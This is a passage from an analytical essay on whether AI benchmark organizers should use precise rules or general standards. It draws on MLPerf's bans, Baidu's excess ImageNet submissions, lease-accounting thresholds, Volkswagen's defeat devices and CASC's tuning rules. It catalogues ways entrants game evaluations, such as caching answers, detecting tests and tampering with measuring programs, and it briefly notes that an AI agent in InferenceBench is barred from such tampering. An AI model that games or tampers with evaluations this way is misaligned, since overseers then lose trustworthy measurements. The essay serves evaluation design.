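Volunteer organizers have an especially strong reason to choose a standard. Precise rules would take them 200 hours to draft before the contest opens, probably in their evenings, while a standard spreads its burden over many entrants, whom the organizers don't have to compensate. A sponsor that paid for the drafting could save the entrants more than it spent.

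A standard also burdens some entrants more than others. A company with lawyers, or with staff who know the panel, can get one opinion on what the standard means and use it for every system it submits. Meta had 27 unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release, and could have spread the cost of one opinion across all of them. Two students who enter one system bear the whole cost themselves, much like Kaplow's dry cleaners. They may also be more cautious. Kaplow notes that uncertainty about what the law requires can lead people to take excessive care, and a team whose reputation depends on a single entry may drop a legitimate method rather than risk disqualification.

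A rule helps such a team only if the team can find and understand it. Diver's tables for pilots are precise, but using them without an adviser takes a lot of work. As a rulebook grows, the provision that applies gets harder to find, and compliance may fall. Redrafting tends to make this worse, because organizers usually close a loophole by adding a clause.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Evaluators often publish the number of entries, and old versions of a contest's rules show how often the organizers changed them. Nobody has measured the other quantities needed to compare the two forms in AI contests, including the hours organizers spend on drafting, the hours panels spend on each entry, the hours entrants spend working out whether a method is allowed, and the share of entrants who don't try to find out. Nobody has also measured how often each form leads to a wrong decision, or how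 much a wrong decision harms those it affects. Tax law is much better documented, and Kaplow cites several empirical studies of complexity and compliance costs.

Posner argues that missing numbers are a serious problem for this analysis. A legislature could hold hearings to estimate them. But if the hearings are thorough enough to show which form is better, they will probably also show whether X is harmful, and the legislature might as well write the rule. If the hearings are narrower, the legislature must first decide whether they are worth their cost. That calculation also has unknown inputs, so the problem repeats without end. The legislature could rely on rough guesses, but Posner asks why legislators would know enough to guess the costs of each form and not enough to settle the content of the law. He finds that legislatures and courts hardly ever make such calculations and mostly copy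 earlier law.

The objection is weaker for drafting and enforcement hours than for errors. A wrong choice near the break-even point wastes little time, about 33 hours at 25 entries. Farther from that point, even a poor estimate leads to the right choice, so an evaluator with 2,000 entries doesn't need to know whether a standard takes 7 hours per entry or 4. Adapting another contest's rule is also a sensible way to save time. If that takes 50 hours instead of 200, the break-even point falls from 31 entries to about 5.

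Error rates are harder to guess, and a wrong guess can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong form, whatever the size of the evaluation. The evaluator could estimate the rates by applying drafts of the rule and the standard to last year's entries and comparing the results with a slower, more careful review. Posner's point would then help the evaluator, because the review would also show which methods a rule needs to name.

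### Costs that only the entrant knows

Entrants know some costs that the evaluator doesn't. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, ask which form works better then. In their main example, a regulator must decide whether to make all banks hold more capital. The extra capital makes the banking system safer, but each bank knows its own cost of holding it and the regulator doesn't.

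Suppose the extra capital brings a public benefit of 0.5 per bank. It costs some banks 0.1 and others 1, and the share of low-cost banks is equally likely to be anything from none to all. A regulator who writes a rule has to act on the expected average cost. Half the banks are expected to have low costs, so that average is 0.55. This is more than the benefit, so the best rule requires no extra capital and the gain is zero.

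Under a standard such as "take due care", the banks act before they know the exact requirement. In the equilibrium the paper examines, low-cost banks add capital and high-cost banks don't. The regulator then requires extra capital from every bank if more than 55 per cent have added it. Banks that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to adjust. After these costs, the average gain is 0.076, so the standard does better than the rule. If the regulator is less uncertain about the share of low-cost banks, with values near one half more likely, the gain falls to 0.046.

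The standard has an advantage only when adjustment is cheap. If adjustment costs more than 0.1, the cost of extra capital for a low-cost bank, the two types of bank behave the same way, so the regulator learns nothing from watching them and the best rule does at least as well as the standard.

The result also changes if one bank is large enough to influence the requirement. When there are many small banks, none of them can affect the regulator's count, so none has a reason to change its behavior to influence the regulator. A single bank with high adjustment costs will hold little capital at first, because it knows the regulator will then give way rather than force a change that costs more than it is worth. A rule prevents this because the regulator commits to the requirement before the bank chooses how much capital to hold. Kotowski and colleagues allow that standards can still work with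 large firms, since a regulator can sometimes learn enough from a strategic firm to justify the distortion.

An AI evaluator could face the same problem when deciding how thoroughly developers must remove near-copies of test questions from their training data. Only the developers know what the filtering costs. If many small teams entered, the evaluator could ask for "reasonable care" and then base the requirement on what most of them managed. But if the contest depended on one famous company, that company could filter lightly and present a finished model. Retraining it might cost so much that the evaluator would hesitate to require more thorough filtering.

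The comparison with banks is imperfect. The model assumes that the regulator can see what each bank has done, enforces perfectly at negligible cost, and orders corrections without fines. But outsiders can rarely inspect training data, and contests often disqualify an entry without letting the entrant correct it. For an entrant, disqualification is like a very high adjustment cost, so an evaluator who punishes wrong guesses this way will probably learn little from watching what entrants do. To learn from a standard, the evaluator needs to apply it to something visible, such as the documentation or code that entrants submit, and to let entrants correct their submissions. With one dominant entrant, it is safer to set the filtering requirement before that company trains its model.

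## Writing precise bans, and how they are evaded

An evaluator who decides that a rule is worth the time it takes to draft still has to work out how to word it. The rules of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, are a detailed attempt. MLPerf's Inference suite measures how fast a computer system runs a trained AI model, for instance how many photographs it can label in a second. In the main division, called closed, every entrant runs equivalent models on the same data, so the only honest way to win is to run them faster. Chip makers enter and advertise their results, which gives them a motive to look for other ways to win.

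### MLPerf's two bans and two lists

The rules for version 0.5 of the MLPerf suite (MLPerf, 2019) contain two bans on test-specific optimization. The first is that a system "should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks". The second forbids an implementation from encoding "any information about the content of the input dataset in any form".

Read literally, the second ban prohibits too much. It would rule out a program built to accept images of 224 by 224 pixels, because that program encodes something about the input, yet MLPerf's own reference models are built this way. Two lists of examples, one of legal techniques and one of illegal ones, make the bans more definite. The reasons in the last column are partly inferred.

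| Technique | Status in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a function with a polynomial approximation | Legal | Works on any input |
| Using different numerical precision for different operations | Legal | Works on any input |
| Storing queries or answers for reuse | Illegal | The test data are few enough to store in full |
| Merging identical queries | Illegal | The test draws samples with repetition |
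| Hard-coding the total number of queries | Illegal | A real service doesn't know it |
| Predicting lulls and spikes from the traffic generator's code | Illegal | Real traffic follows no published program |
| Deleting non-zero weights (pruning) | Illegal | Entrants would no longer be running the same model |

Some of these bans rule out good engineering. Translation services store their translations of common phrases such as "I love you" because translating them again each time would be wasteful. MLPerf forbids this because the benefit varies too much between applications to simulate fairly. It also has an open division, where entrants may change the model, so they can still submit results that use a banned technique. The chip maker AMD entered a pruned version of a large Llama model in that division in September 2025.

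MLPerf's provision on quantization is cleverly drafted but leaves its limit vague. Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model runs faster. An entrant could abuse it by retraining the model for the test and passing off the new weights as the output of a "quantization method". MLPerf therefore bans any method whose description is similar in size to the weights it produces. A page of code can't contain millions of retrained weights, and a reviewer can check its length without knowing what the entrant intended. The description must be "much much smaller" than the weights, but the rules give no ratio.

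Both lists are introduced as examples, "not limited to" what they contain. An entrant with a technique on neither list could ask for it to be added to the legal list, at least five weeks before the deadline. If it was approved, everyone could use it without having to guess whether the general bans covered it. Elsewhere the drafters appealed to entrants' good character. They allowed entrants to pad images to any size, but told them "don't be creative". They also acknowledged that an entrant with a noisy system could gain by running the test many times and reporting the best run, called this "very naughty", and asked people not to do it.

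### What MLPerf has changed since 2019

MLPerf's early rules depended heavily on entrants' honesty and on competitors reading each other's code. In the first round, in October 2019, reviewers found about 40 problems among roughly 180 closed-division results, some caused by misreading the rules. MLPerf has since added more checks.

One automatic test for stored answers compares the system's speed on repeated queries with its speed on queries that are all different. If the repeated ones run much faster, the system is probably reusing earlier work. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* require such compliance runs in the closed division but not in the open one. According to MLPerf's test documentation, the tests can reveal an anomaly but are not meant to establish its cause. The entrant then has to explain the anomaly.

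Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, suggests that an auditor ask the entrant to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that computes its answers will then give bad ones at about the same speed, while a system that looks up stored answers will still give good ones. There is no test this clear for tuning to the input data or to the particular model. The entrant has to show that the software can also optimize other models, or the same model with different dimensions. The auditor then decides whether the evidence is good enough, and so applies the ban much like a standard even though it is worded as a rule.

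For version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) relaxed its restriction on speculative decoding in unusually precise terms. In speculative decoding, a small helper model drafts several words ahead and the main model checks them together. The more drafts the main model accepts, the faster the system runs. An entrant could therefore gain speed by training the helper on text like the test's, with no benefit to users who ask about other things. MLCommons allowed speculative decoding for one workload, the interactive version of the DeepSeek-R1 model, and fixed the helper, the number of drafting steps (three) and the method of choosing drafts. Entrants may not retrain the helper or quantize its weights. Quantizing them could be sensible in a commercial service, so the ban is somewhat overinclusive.

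The same release used separate datasets to measure speed and accuracy on another model, GPT-OSS 120B, whereas earlier benchmarks in the suite had used one dataset for both. An entrant could therefore run a less accurate system for the speed test than for the accuracy test. In response, MLCommons added two checks. The first tests the system on science questions from the accuracy data while it runs in speed mode, leaving out the mathematics and coding questions because they would take too much computing time. The second requires the average answer length to be within 10 per cent of the reference system's. If the reference average is 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), an entry must average between 1,125 and 1,375.

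When the entrant is an AI agent, the ban also has to apply to the agent itself. *InferenceBench* (2026) asks agents to build a fast system for running a given model on one graphics processor. Its prompt lists prohibited acts, including sending the work to an outside service, tampering with the measuring program and swapping the model for another. All three are specific acts that can leave traces in files or network logs.

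### Where MLPerf still relies on judgment

The committee that reviews MLPerf entries consists largely of the entrants' own representatives, who may vote even on their own submissions. Under the MLPerf submission rules as of May 2024, two thirds of the submitters can vote to depart from the rules or to exclude an entry that conflicts with the benchmark's purpose, for example because it is "deceptive" or "not of interest to the community". The committee can also waive a flaw that changes performance by less than 2 per cent and doesn't alter the ranking, if the entrant promises to fix it next time.

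The committee thus has a general power to override the precise rules, whether to permit something or to forbid it. Its decisions set no precedents, so the organizers are supposed to write any worth keeping into the rules through the normal process. Until they do, newcomers learn little from these decisions, because both the decisions and the committee's deliberations are confidential.

### Baidu and two submissions a week

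The most famous dispute over a precise ban in machine learning concerned a one-sentence rule. The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in labelling photographs. Outside the contest, researchers could upload their programs' labels to a server, which scored them against hidden answers. According to ImageNet's first announcement of the incident, the server's page read: "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

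In 2015 a team at Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58 per cent, compared with 4.8 for Google and 4.94 for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). On May 14 the ImageNet organizers noticed irregularities in the server's records. ImageNet (2015) reported on June 2 that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28 and May 13, including more than 40 in the five days from March 15 to 19. A team keeping to two submissions a week would have made about 48 over the whole period.

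The organizers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked Baidu not to submit to the server or the challenge for 12 months, because any new system might build on what the team had learned. In a message sent through the organizers, the team's leader, Ren Wu, apologized for "this mistake".

Wu later defended the submissions in a statement quoted by AIwire (2015), arguing that "you" in the server's sentence meant one individual, and that a limit on teams would have been worded "your team". The paper had five authors, so on this reading they could have made about 260 submissions (five people, two a week, for 26 weeks), well above the 200 they made.

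The sentence can be read that way, but the records don't fit that reading well. Under that reading, five people could have made 10 submissions in a week, or 20 in five days that straddled two weeks, but the team made more than 40. Five people also wouldn't have needed 30 accounts. The blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* adds that a limit per person would reward teams for recruiting extra members, and that no other team seems to have read the rule that way. Baidu's team had submitted more often than all the other teams combined.

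Baidu did not adopt Wu's reading either. The company first called the excess an "honest mistake", as Chen reported for the *South China Morning Post*, but later announced "zero tolerance". Its review found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and VentureBeat reported that Baidu had fired Wu.

### What a submission cap catches and misses

The organizers limited submissions to prevent overfitting to the hidden test, not because they objected to uploading files as such. A server log doesn't show overfitting, but it does record submissions. They gave two reasons why extra submissions distort results. A team can test many nearly identical systems and publish the one that scored best by chance. It can also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, a decision it should base on the training and validation data.

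A rough calculation suggests that the second reason is the more serious. For a system with an error rate of 4.58 per cent on 100,000 images, the luck of which images are in the test gives the score a standard deviation of:

√(0.0458 × 0.9542 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00066, or 0.066 percentage points

If a team tested 200 equally good variants whose errors were independent, the best score would beat the average by about 2.75 standard deviations, or 0.18 points. With 48 variants, the gain would be 0.15 points. Variants of one system make many of the same mistakes, so the true gains would be smaller. Baidu led Google by 0.22 points, so picking the variant that scored highest by chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead. A cap of 48 variants would also have removed little of the gain from picking it.

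In a 2015 study of leaderboards of this kind, Blum and Hardt showed that overfitting can grow with the square root of the number of submissions when each one builds on earlier scores. At that rate, going from 48 to 200 submissions would roughly double it. This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that Baidu's team came near it.

The cap also fails to prevent much test-specific optimization. It limits the rate of submissions but not the total, so a patient team could make 208 in two years without breaking it. Teams can also trade results with each other, or build a private imitation of the test and tune on that as often as they like. Yet the cap stops a student whose third upload of the week only corrects a badly formatted file.

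Better drafting would close some of these gaps. For example:

> A team may make at most two scored submissions in any seven days and 50 in total. A team includes everyone who works on the system, whatever accounts they use. Files that the server rejects do not count.

This wording rules out Wu's reading, stops the patient team and spares the student. It does not settle whether two laboratories of the same company are one team. MLPerf's voting rules treat an organization and its parents, subsidiaries and affiliates as one. An evaluator could borrow that clause, but would still have to decide how to treat entrants who share code but not an owner.

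### Why precise wording invites creative compliance

Wu's argument resembles ones that tax and company lawyers make professionally. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan developed the theory of creative compliance in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), an article on company accounts. They use "formalism" to mean an approach to law that relies on precise rules, literal reading and the legal form of a transaction. Formalism is attractive because it is predictable. But a well-advised company can also learn from a precise rule exactly what it has to avoid, and then redesign the transaction so that the rule no longer covers it.

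British corporate groups at the time could keep a company's debts out of their accounts by controlling it without making it a legal subsidiary. A group had to include its subsidiaries' debts, and the law defined a subsidiary partly by whether the parent held more than half of the equity shares or controlled who sat on the board. A group could instead hold exactly half the shares, appoint half the directors, and give its own directors more votes than the others. Parliament widened the definition in 1989 to cover voting power and "dominant influence".

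McBarnet and Whelan did not conclude that broad principles would solve the problem. Companies and their advisers ask what a principle means, regulators issue guidance, and the guidance gradually becomes a new set of precise rules to work around. Regulators who resist requests for guidance face the complaint that nobody can know the law in advance. Researchers have since run experiments to test how far vaguer wording restrains auditors and tax advisers.

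### Leases just below 90 per cent

Lease accounting offers a long test of the theory, with numbers. A company that borrows money to buy a machine shows the machine and the debt on its balance sheet. For decades, a company that leased the machine could often show neither. In 1976 the US Financial Accounting Standards Board tried to separate genuine rentals from purchases in disguise with its Statement No. 13, known as FAS 13. A lease counted as a purchase, called a capital lease, if it met any one of four tests. Two concerned the transfer of ownership and the right to buy cheaply at the end. The other two had numerical thresholds:

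lease term ≥ 75% of the machine's estimated economic life

present value of the minimum lease payments ≥ 90% of the machine's fair value

Present value is what future payments are worth today, after discounting for interest. Any other lease was an operating lease and stayed off the balance sheet.

Take a machine worth $1,000,000 that should last ten years. A company leases it for seven years, which is 70 per cent of its life, and pays at the end of each year. At 8 per cent interest, seven annual payments of $1 are worth $5.206 today. The rest depends on the rent:

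$173,000 × 5.206 ≈ $900,700, or 90.1% of fair value: capital lease

$172,000 × 5.206 ≈ $895,500, or 89.5% of fair value: operating lease

The company keeps a liability of about $900,000 out of its accounts by negotiating $1,000 a year off the rent. If it has $2 million of other liabilities and $1 million of equity, its ratio of liabilities to equity is 2.0 with the cheaper lease and 2.9 with the more expensive one, although the two leases are otherwise identical.

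The company may not need the discount. If it can justify an interest rate of 9 per cent instead of 8, the multiplier falls to 5.033, and the lease at $173,000 comes to 87.1 per cent. The machine's life is also an estimate. If the estimate is nine years instead of ten, a seven-year lease covers 78 per cent of the machine's life and fails the other test. With a numerical threshold, the comparison required no judgment, but the figures being compared still did, and an auditor would find a small bias in them hard to challenge.

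Advisers found subtler methods. If the company guaranteed the machine's value at the end of the lease, the guaranteed amount counted towards the company's 90 per cent. If it paid an unrelated insurer to guarantee that value instead, the amount counted towards the lessor's 90 per cent but not the company's. The lessor could then treat the machine as sold while the company treated it as rented, so the machine appeared on neither balance sheet.

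A 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas found that companies had moved from capital leases to operating leases after FAS 13 took effect. In 2005 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that listed companies owed about $1.25 trillion in undiscounted future payments on operating leases. That figure gives an idea of how much the threshold left out, but it doesn't measure evasion, because it includes ordinary rentals of shops and offices that nobody designed around a threshold.

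The replacement rules removed most of the reward for staying below the thresholds. Under the international standard IFRS 16 and the American Topic 842, both issued in 2016, companies put nearly all leases on the balance sheet, whatever share of the machine's life or value they cover. American companies still divide leases into two classes, and the guidance still lists the 75 and 90 per cent thresholds as one reasonable way to do it, but the class now mainly affects how companies report the expense.

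Both standards let companies leave out leases of 12 months or less, so a company could try to stay under the limit by renting an office for a year at a time, indefinitely. To prevent this, the lease term includes any renewal that the tenant is "reasonably certain" to choose. Deciding what is reasonably certain takes judgment, so the drafters used a small general standard to protect a precise exemption.

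If a contest bans training data that are more than 95 per cent similar to a test question, entrants have an incentive to keep data that are 94 per cent similar. An evaluator can reduce this incentive by reporting scores separately for questions with and without close matches in the training data. The score that matters is then the one for questions without close matches, which keeping such data would not raise.

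### Cars that passed the test

European emissions law combined a numerical limit with a fixed test, much as a benchmark does. The Euro 5 standard allowed a diesel car to emit up to 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and Euro 6 reduced this to 80. Laboratories measured emissions with the car on rollers, at between 20 and 30 °C. Every car followed the same pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, and manufacturers knew the full pattern in advance.

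Many cars met the limit in the laboratory but greatly exceeded it on the road. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, collected road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, whose emissions averaged about seven times the Euro 6 limit. That gap alone doesn't prove cheating, since hard acceleration and steep hills also raise emissions. A manufacturer could meet the limit honestly on the test but fail to control emissions in other conditions, which is analogous to overfitting.

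Legislators had foreseen part of the problem and banned "defeat devices". The US definition covers a device that makes the emission controls less effective under conditions a driver can reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. Exceptions include conditions that the official test substantially covers, devices needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident, and devices needed only to start the engine. When manufacturers apply for approval, they must also disclose and justify every device that adjusts the controls.

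The EU definition, in Regulation 715/2007, covers any element of design that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" to adjust the emission controls and makes them less effective in normal use. The regulation has similar exceptions, but its exception for protecting the engine is worded more narrowly. The device must be needed to protect the engine "against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle".

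Both definitions depend on a device's effect on emissions in normal driving, not on whether it recognizes the test, so they cover more than MLPerf's ban on detecting benchmarks. A car that reduced its emissions controls whenever the air was cold would not violate a ban on test detection, because it would behave the same way in a cold laboratory and on a cold street. The emissions definitions would still cover it unless an exception applied.

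Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, along with speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements showing that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using a defeat device, and Volkswagen admitted it within days. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

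In the United States, the breach was easy to establish once investigators had the facts, partly because Volkswagen had not disclosed the software. In Britain, the company continued to deny that the same software was a defeat device under EU law. The High Court in London rejected that argument in April 2020, more than four years after the company's admission in the United States.

### The disputed exception for protecting engines

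The longer European dispute was about software that responded to temperature rather than recognizing the test. Diesel engines reduce nitrogen oxides by feeding some of the exhaust back into the cylinders. This can leave deposits, particularly in cold weather, and manufacturers programmed the system to work fully only within a range of temperatures. In one group of Volkswagen cars, the range was 15 to 33 °C. The official test was run at temperatures well within that range, but Germany's average annual temperature is about 10 °C. Volkswagen introduced this temperature window in the same update that removed its test-recognition software, and the German vehicle authority approved the update.

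Manufacturers relied on the engine-protection exception. In December 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-693/18 that a device must prevent sudden and exceptional damage to qualify, and that slowing the ageing or clogging of an engine is not enough. In three judgments of July 14, 2022, the court applied this reasoning to the temperature window. The exception covers a device only if it is strictly necessary to avoid an immediate risk of damage serious enough to endanger people while the car is being driven, and no other technical solution existed when the car was approved. Even then, the device is illegal if it would have to operate for most of the year, because the exception would apply more often than the ban.

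The court's reading makes sense of the regulation, but it was not obvious from the words "damage or accident", and a national regulator had accepted the manufacturers' reading for years. The regulation needed a general prohibition in addition to the fixed test, because the numerical limit alone would have allowed the temperature window. But the manufacturers, the regulator and the courts then had to argue over the exception to that prohibition, while cars with the disputed software stayed on the road.

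On May 26, 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud over the original software and sentenced two of them to prison. On August 1, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-666/23 that approval of the vehicle or the device by the authorities doesn't free a manufacturer from liability to buyers. In October, the High Court in London began a trial of claims against Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The companies denied using illegal devices.

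An evaluator who writes a broad ban with an exception should expect entrants to argue about the exception. Suppose a benchmark forbids systems from treating test questions differently "unless this is necessary for reliability". Any entrant could argue that reliability requires more computing time on exam-format questions. It would help if the evaluator required entrants to disclose every such feature before the test and approved each one by name, much as MLPerf's entrants can ask to have a technique added to the legal list. The August 2025 ruling is a warning that approval may not protect an entrant later. If it doesn't, the evaluator has not created a safe harbour and should tell entrants so.

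### What precise rules do well

ImageNet's organizers, by contrast, dealt with Baidu quickly. They noticed the irregularities on May 14, contacted the Baidu team on May 17 and gave them a decision on May 22. They had a numerical limit and a log to check against it. The dispute over temperature windows took years to produce a ruling, although the regulators had access to the cars and far more money.

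The organizers also didn't have to show that Baidu's score was inflated, which might have been impossible. They wrote that the results "may not be directly comparable" and declined to interpret them. Under a ban on "overfitting to the test set", they would have needed new photographs, a copy of Baidu's system and an argument about how large a gap between the original and new scores counted as overfitting. But their finding didn't establish how good the system was.

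Precise rules also tell people in advance what is banned. A team that wonders whether it may submit a third time this week can find out by reading one sentence, and most teams evidently did. Under FAS 13, an accountant could classify an ordinary lease in a few minutes, and two accountants using the same estimates would reach the same answer. Evasion is also easier to spot, because getting round a clear rule takes work that is hard to explain as a mistake, such as submitting from 30 accounts.

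Evasion can also have a real cost. To get below 90 per cent without adjusting the estimates, a lessor had to accept lower rent or take more of the risk that the machine would be worth little at the end of the lease. In the example, that cost was only $1,000 a year, against a liability of $900,000. If the company had had to give up half the machine's life to keep the lease off its balance sheet, the lease would have been much closer to the genuine rental that the rule was meant to allow. A drafter can therefore test a proposed threshold by working out the easiest way to get just below it and checking whether an entrant who did that would still cause the harm.

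## Writing a ban that says methods must generalize

Tuning to a test's general character involves no threshold, so nobody can work out the easiest way to get just below one. CASC, the annual contest for theorem provers, bans the worst of this tuning in general terms. Sutcliffe sets out the 2026 rules, in which one paragraph contains six provisions. They differ greatly in how much they leave to the judgment of the panel, three researchers who don't compete.

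| Provision | Form | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques must be general purpose and "expected to extend usefully to new unseen problems" | Standard | What counts as useful, and on which problems |
| No stored information about individual problems that might appear, or about their solutions | Mostly a rule | When a setting amounts to information about a problem |
| No strategies, or choice of strategies, based on individual problems or their solutions | Worded as a rule | What "based on" means |
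| Machine learning must generalize enough to avoid specializing to individual problems | Standard | How much is enough |
| The system description must explain any such tuning or training | Rule about disclosure | How much detail to give |
| The panel may disqualify a system it deems problem specific | A power | Whether to use it |

The contest can't be applying the third provision literally, even though it looks precise. Vampire's developers have long tuned each strategy to a particular library problem, so each is "based on" an individual problem in the ordinary sense. Yet Vampire won three divisions of the previous contest and entered again in 2026. The provision makes more sense if it concerns what a strategy does rather than how it was found. A strategy found on one problem and kept because it solves fifty others is reasonably general. But the panel then has to decide how many others are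 enough, so the provision works as a standard.

Some of CASC's precise rules support the clause. The 2023 rules in CASC's *Design and Organization* let entrants supply different start-up scripts for two divisions only if the divisions had different kinds of time limit, or if one asked for proofs and the other for models. Entrants therefore had to use the same script for three theorem-proving divisions. The organizers offered a tool that detects a problem's class, so a prover could still change its settings for each class, but it had to identify the class from the problem itself, as it would for an ordinary user.

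### Why the organizers first refused a tuning rule

The ban on storing information about individual problems dates from the first contest, in 1996. That contest also tried to separate "monolithic" provers from "compositional" ones, which pick a subprogram to suit each problem. If a compositional prover had solved the most problems in a division, the organizers would also have declared the best monolithic one a winner. *The Development of CASC* (Pelletier, Sutcliffe and Suttner, 2002) reports that they dropped the distinction after one year. Some provers that seemed monolithic also adapted to the problem, and it wasn't clear how much adaptation made a prover compositional.

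By 1998 some entrants were tuning their provers only for the problems eligible for that year's contest, without caring how they did on others. Entrants also argued about a different practice in Waldmeister, a prover that checked whether each problem concerned groups, rings or some other known theory and chose its search settings accordingly. Other entrants complained about this before the 1999 contest, the debate became acrimonious, and some of them lobbied for rules to limit tuning.

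The organizers refused because they could not identify a sharp border between acceptable and unacceptable tuning, and they thought it would be extremely difficult to check whether entrants had complied. They tried withholding the list of eligible problems, but entrants could still estimate what was on it. In 2001 the organizers drew problems from an unreleased version of the library, so entrants could not tune for all of them.

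The organizers adopted a general clause anyway. Sutcliffe (2002), in *The CADE-18 ATP System Competition (CASC-18)*, announced that they had "clarified" the limits on tuning, and the rules for that year require strategies to be general purpose. The clause answers the first of the two objections, since a standard doesn't need a sharp border. It doesn't answer the second, because a panel that can't tell whether an entrant has tuned too much will find it no easier to tell whether the tuning was general purpose.

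The clause did not stop Waldmeister from entering again in 2002. According to a 2026 entrant who continues its design, Waldmeister won its division every time it was ranked between 1997 and 2014. Letting it compete seems right under the clause, because settings that suit group theory help with any problem in group theory, including ones nobody has written yet.

### What changed between 2004 and 2026

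The wording on CASC's page for the 2004 contest is almost identical to the 2002 wording. Most of it remains in 2026, with changes in scope.

| Subject | 2004 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored information | Anything "specifically about TPTP problems" | Individual problems that might appear, or their solutions |
| Strategies | Not based on features of "a few specific" library problems | Not based on individual problems or their solutions |
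| "General purpose" | Covers strategies and how a prover selects them | Covers all techniques |
| Learning | Must generalize, and must not learn "at the individual problem level" | Must generalize enough to avoid specializing to individual problems |
| Disqualification | Only the general power over entrants who break the rules | Adds a power aimed at problem-specific systems |

The sources give no reasons for most of these changes, but some are easy to guess. A ban limited to TPTP problems doesn't cover problems from elsewhere, and CASC has often used other collections. According to TPTP, the organizers of the 2012 contest controlled access to two outside problem sets so that entrants would comply with the tuning restrictions. The new phrase, "problems that might appear in the competition", covers problems from any source.

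The change to the learning provision matters more. The 2004 version restricted how a system learned, while the 2026 version restricts the result. A prover that learns from proofs has to learn from individual ones, so the older wording could have banned most current learning methods. One example is Enigma, a version of the prover E that uses machine learning to pick promising formulas. In *The 10th IJCAR Automated Theorem Proving System Competition* (Sutcliffe, 2021), Enigma's developers describe running E on the TPTP library, training on the proofs it found and repeating the process several times. Enigma came second in the main first-order division in 2020, solving 401 of 500 problems. The newer wording allows this kind of training if what the system learns is useful beyond the training problems, so nobody can tell whether a system complies by looking at the training procedure alone.

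The 2023 clause also ended with "If you are in doubt, contact the competition organizer." The 2026 clause omits that sentence, but entrants have probably lost little in practice, because the contest's web page still invites questions by email. Neither version guarantees that an answer will bind the panel or that other entrants will see it, so neither creates a safe harbour.

In 2004 entrants had to submit source code, and the organizers built each program from it. In 2026 entrants submit a finished package and send the source separately, and the organizers rely on what Sutcliffe calls the "trusting assumption" that the two correspond. The organizers publish both after the contest, so rivals can inspect them.

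### "No cheating is allowed"

CASC's catch-all provision has kept the same four words since the 1990s and is reserved for "unforeseen circumstances". It comes with powers to disqualify entrants for unfairness and to adjust the rules if somebody misuses them.

The sentence gives entrants almost no guidance. An entrant who wants to know whether a method is cheating has to consult the other rules or guess what the panel would think. An entrant who honestly believes that everybody tunes to the library learns nothing from the sentence. Its value is in covering conduct that no drafter would have listed but that most entrants would recognize as unfair.

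An incident from 2000 shows how hard such conduct can be to classify. CASC uses only problems of moderate difficulty, and it then calculated difficulty partly from performance data that developers supplied. Pelletier and colleagues report that some entrants worked out how this made a problem eligible and submitted data that shifted eligibility in their favour. If the data were true, these entrants had broken no precise rule, but a panel could fairly have called it misuse because they had influenced which problems the competition could use. Pelletier and colleagues mention no penalty.

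CASC tests for some foreseeable tricks, which is more useful than relying on the catch-all. A prover could score well by answering "yes" to every problem in a division where every conjecture is provable. The organizers therefore submit false conjectures to each prover beforehand. In 2002 they noted that this would also expose a program that waited a plausible length of time before claiming success. They don't need to show that the entrant meant to cheat, because a prover that "proves" a false statement has failed whatever the reason.

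### Disqualifications for wrong answers and for tuning

Panels have disqualified provers for unsoundness, which means claiming to prove something false or to disprove something true. About a month after the 1999 contest, E and a second prover that used E as a component were found to be unsound in rare circumstances. The panel removed both from the ranking, although the bug was accidental and further tests indicated that it hadn't affected either prover's results. Under the rules since 2002, a prover found to be unsound after the contest keeps its place if the fault can be shown to have played no part in the contest.

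Sutcliffe's report on the 2020 contest describes a case on each side of this line. A last-minute code change caused the prover iProver to declare one provable problem unprovable. The panel disqualified it from the division for disproving conjectures but let a repaired version run there unranked. The repaired version solved 183 of 250 problems, which would have put it second. After the contest, the developer of another prover, Zipperposition, found a bug that could produce incorrect proofs. An investigation showed that the faulty inference rule mattered for only two problems in the library, neither of which the contest had used. The organizers checked every proof Zipperposition had produced, and the panel imposed no penalty.

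Neither the 2020 report nor Pelletier and colleagues' history of the first six contests records a disqualification for tuning to particular problems. The history ends in 2001, before the general-purpose wording appears in the rules, so it provides little evidence of how panels have used that wording. The 2020 report is better evidence, though only for one year, because CASC promises to explain every disqualification in its reports.

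One explanation is that the clause deters entrants. Some system descriptions from 2026 seem to have been written with it in mind. The developer of Connect++ states that the prover doesn't try to tune its search to the characteristics of individual problems. Drodi's developer gives a technical reason why its learning should be general. Drodi trains on library problems, but for each formula it records only features such as how many arguments a function takes, not which function it is. It therefore can't learn to treat a particular function name differently. It also uses the same learned data in two divisions. This supports the claim of generality, although a system could still fit statistical patterns in the library without storing any names.

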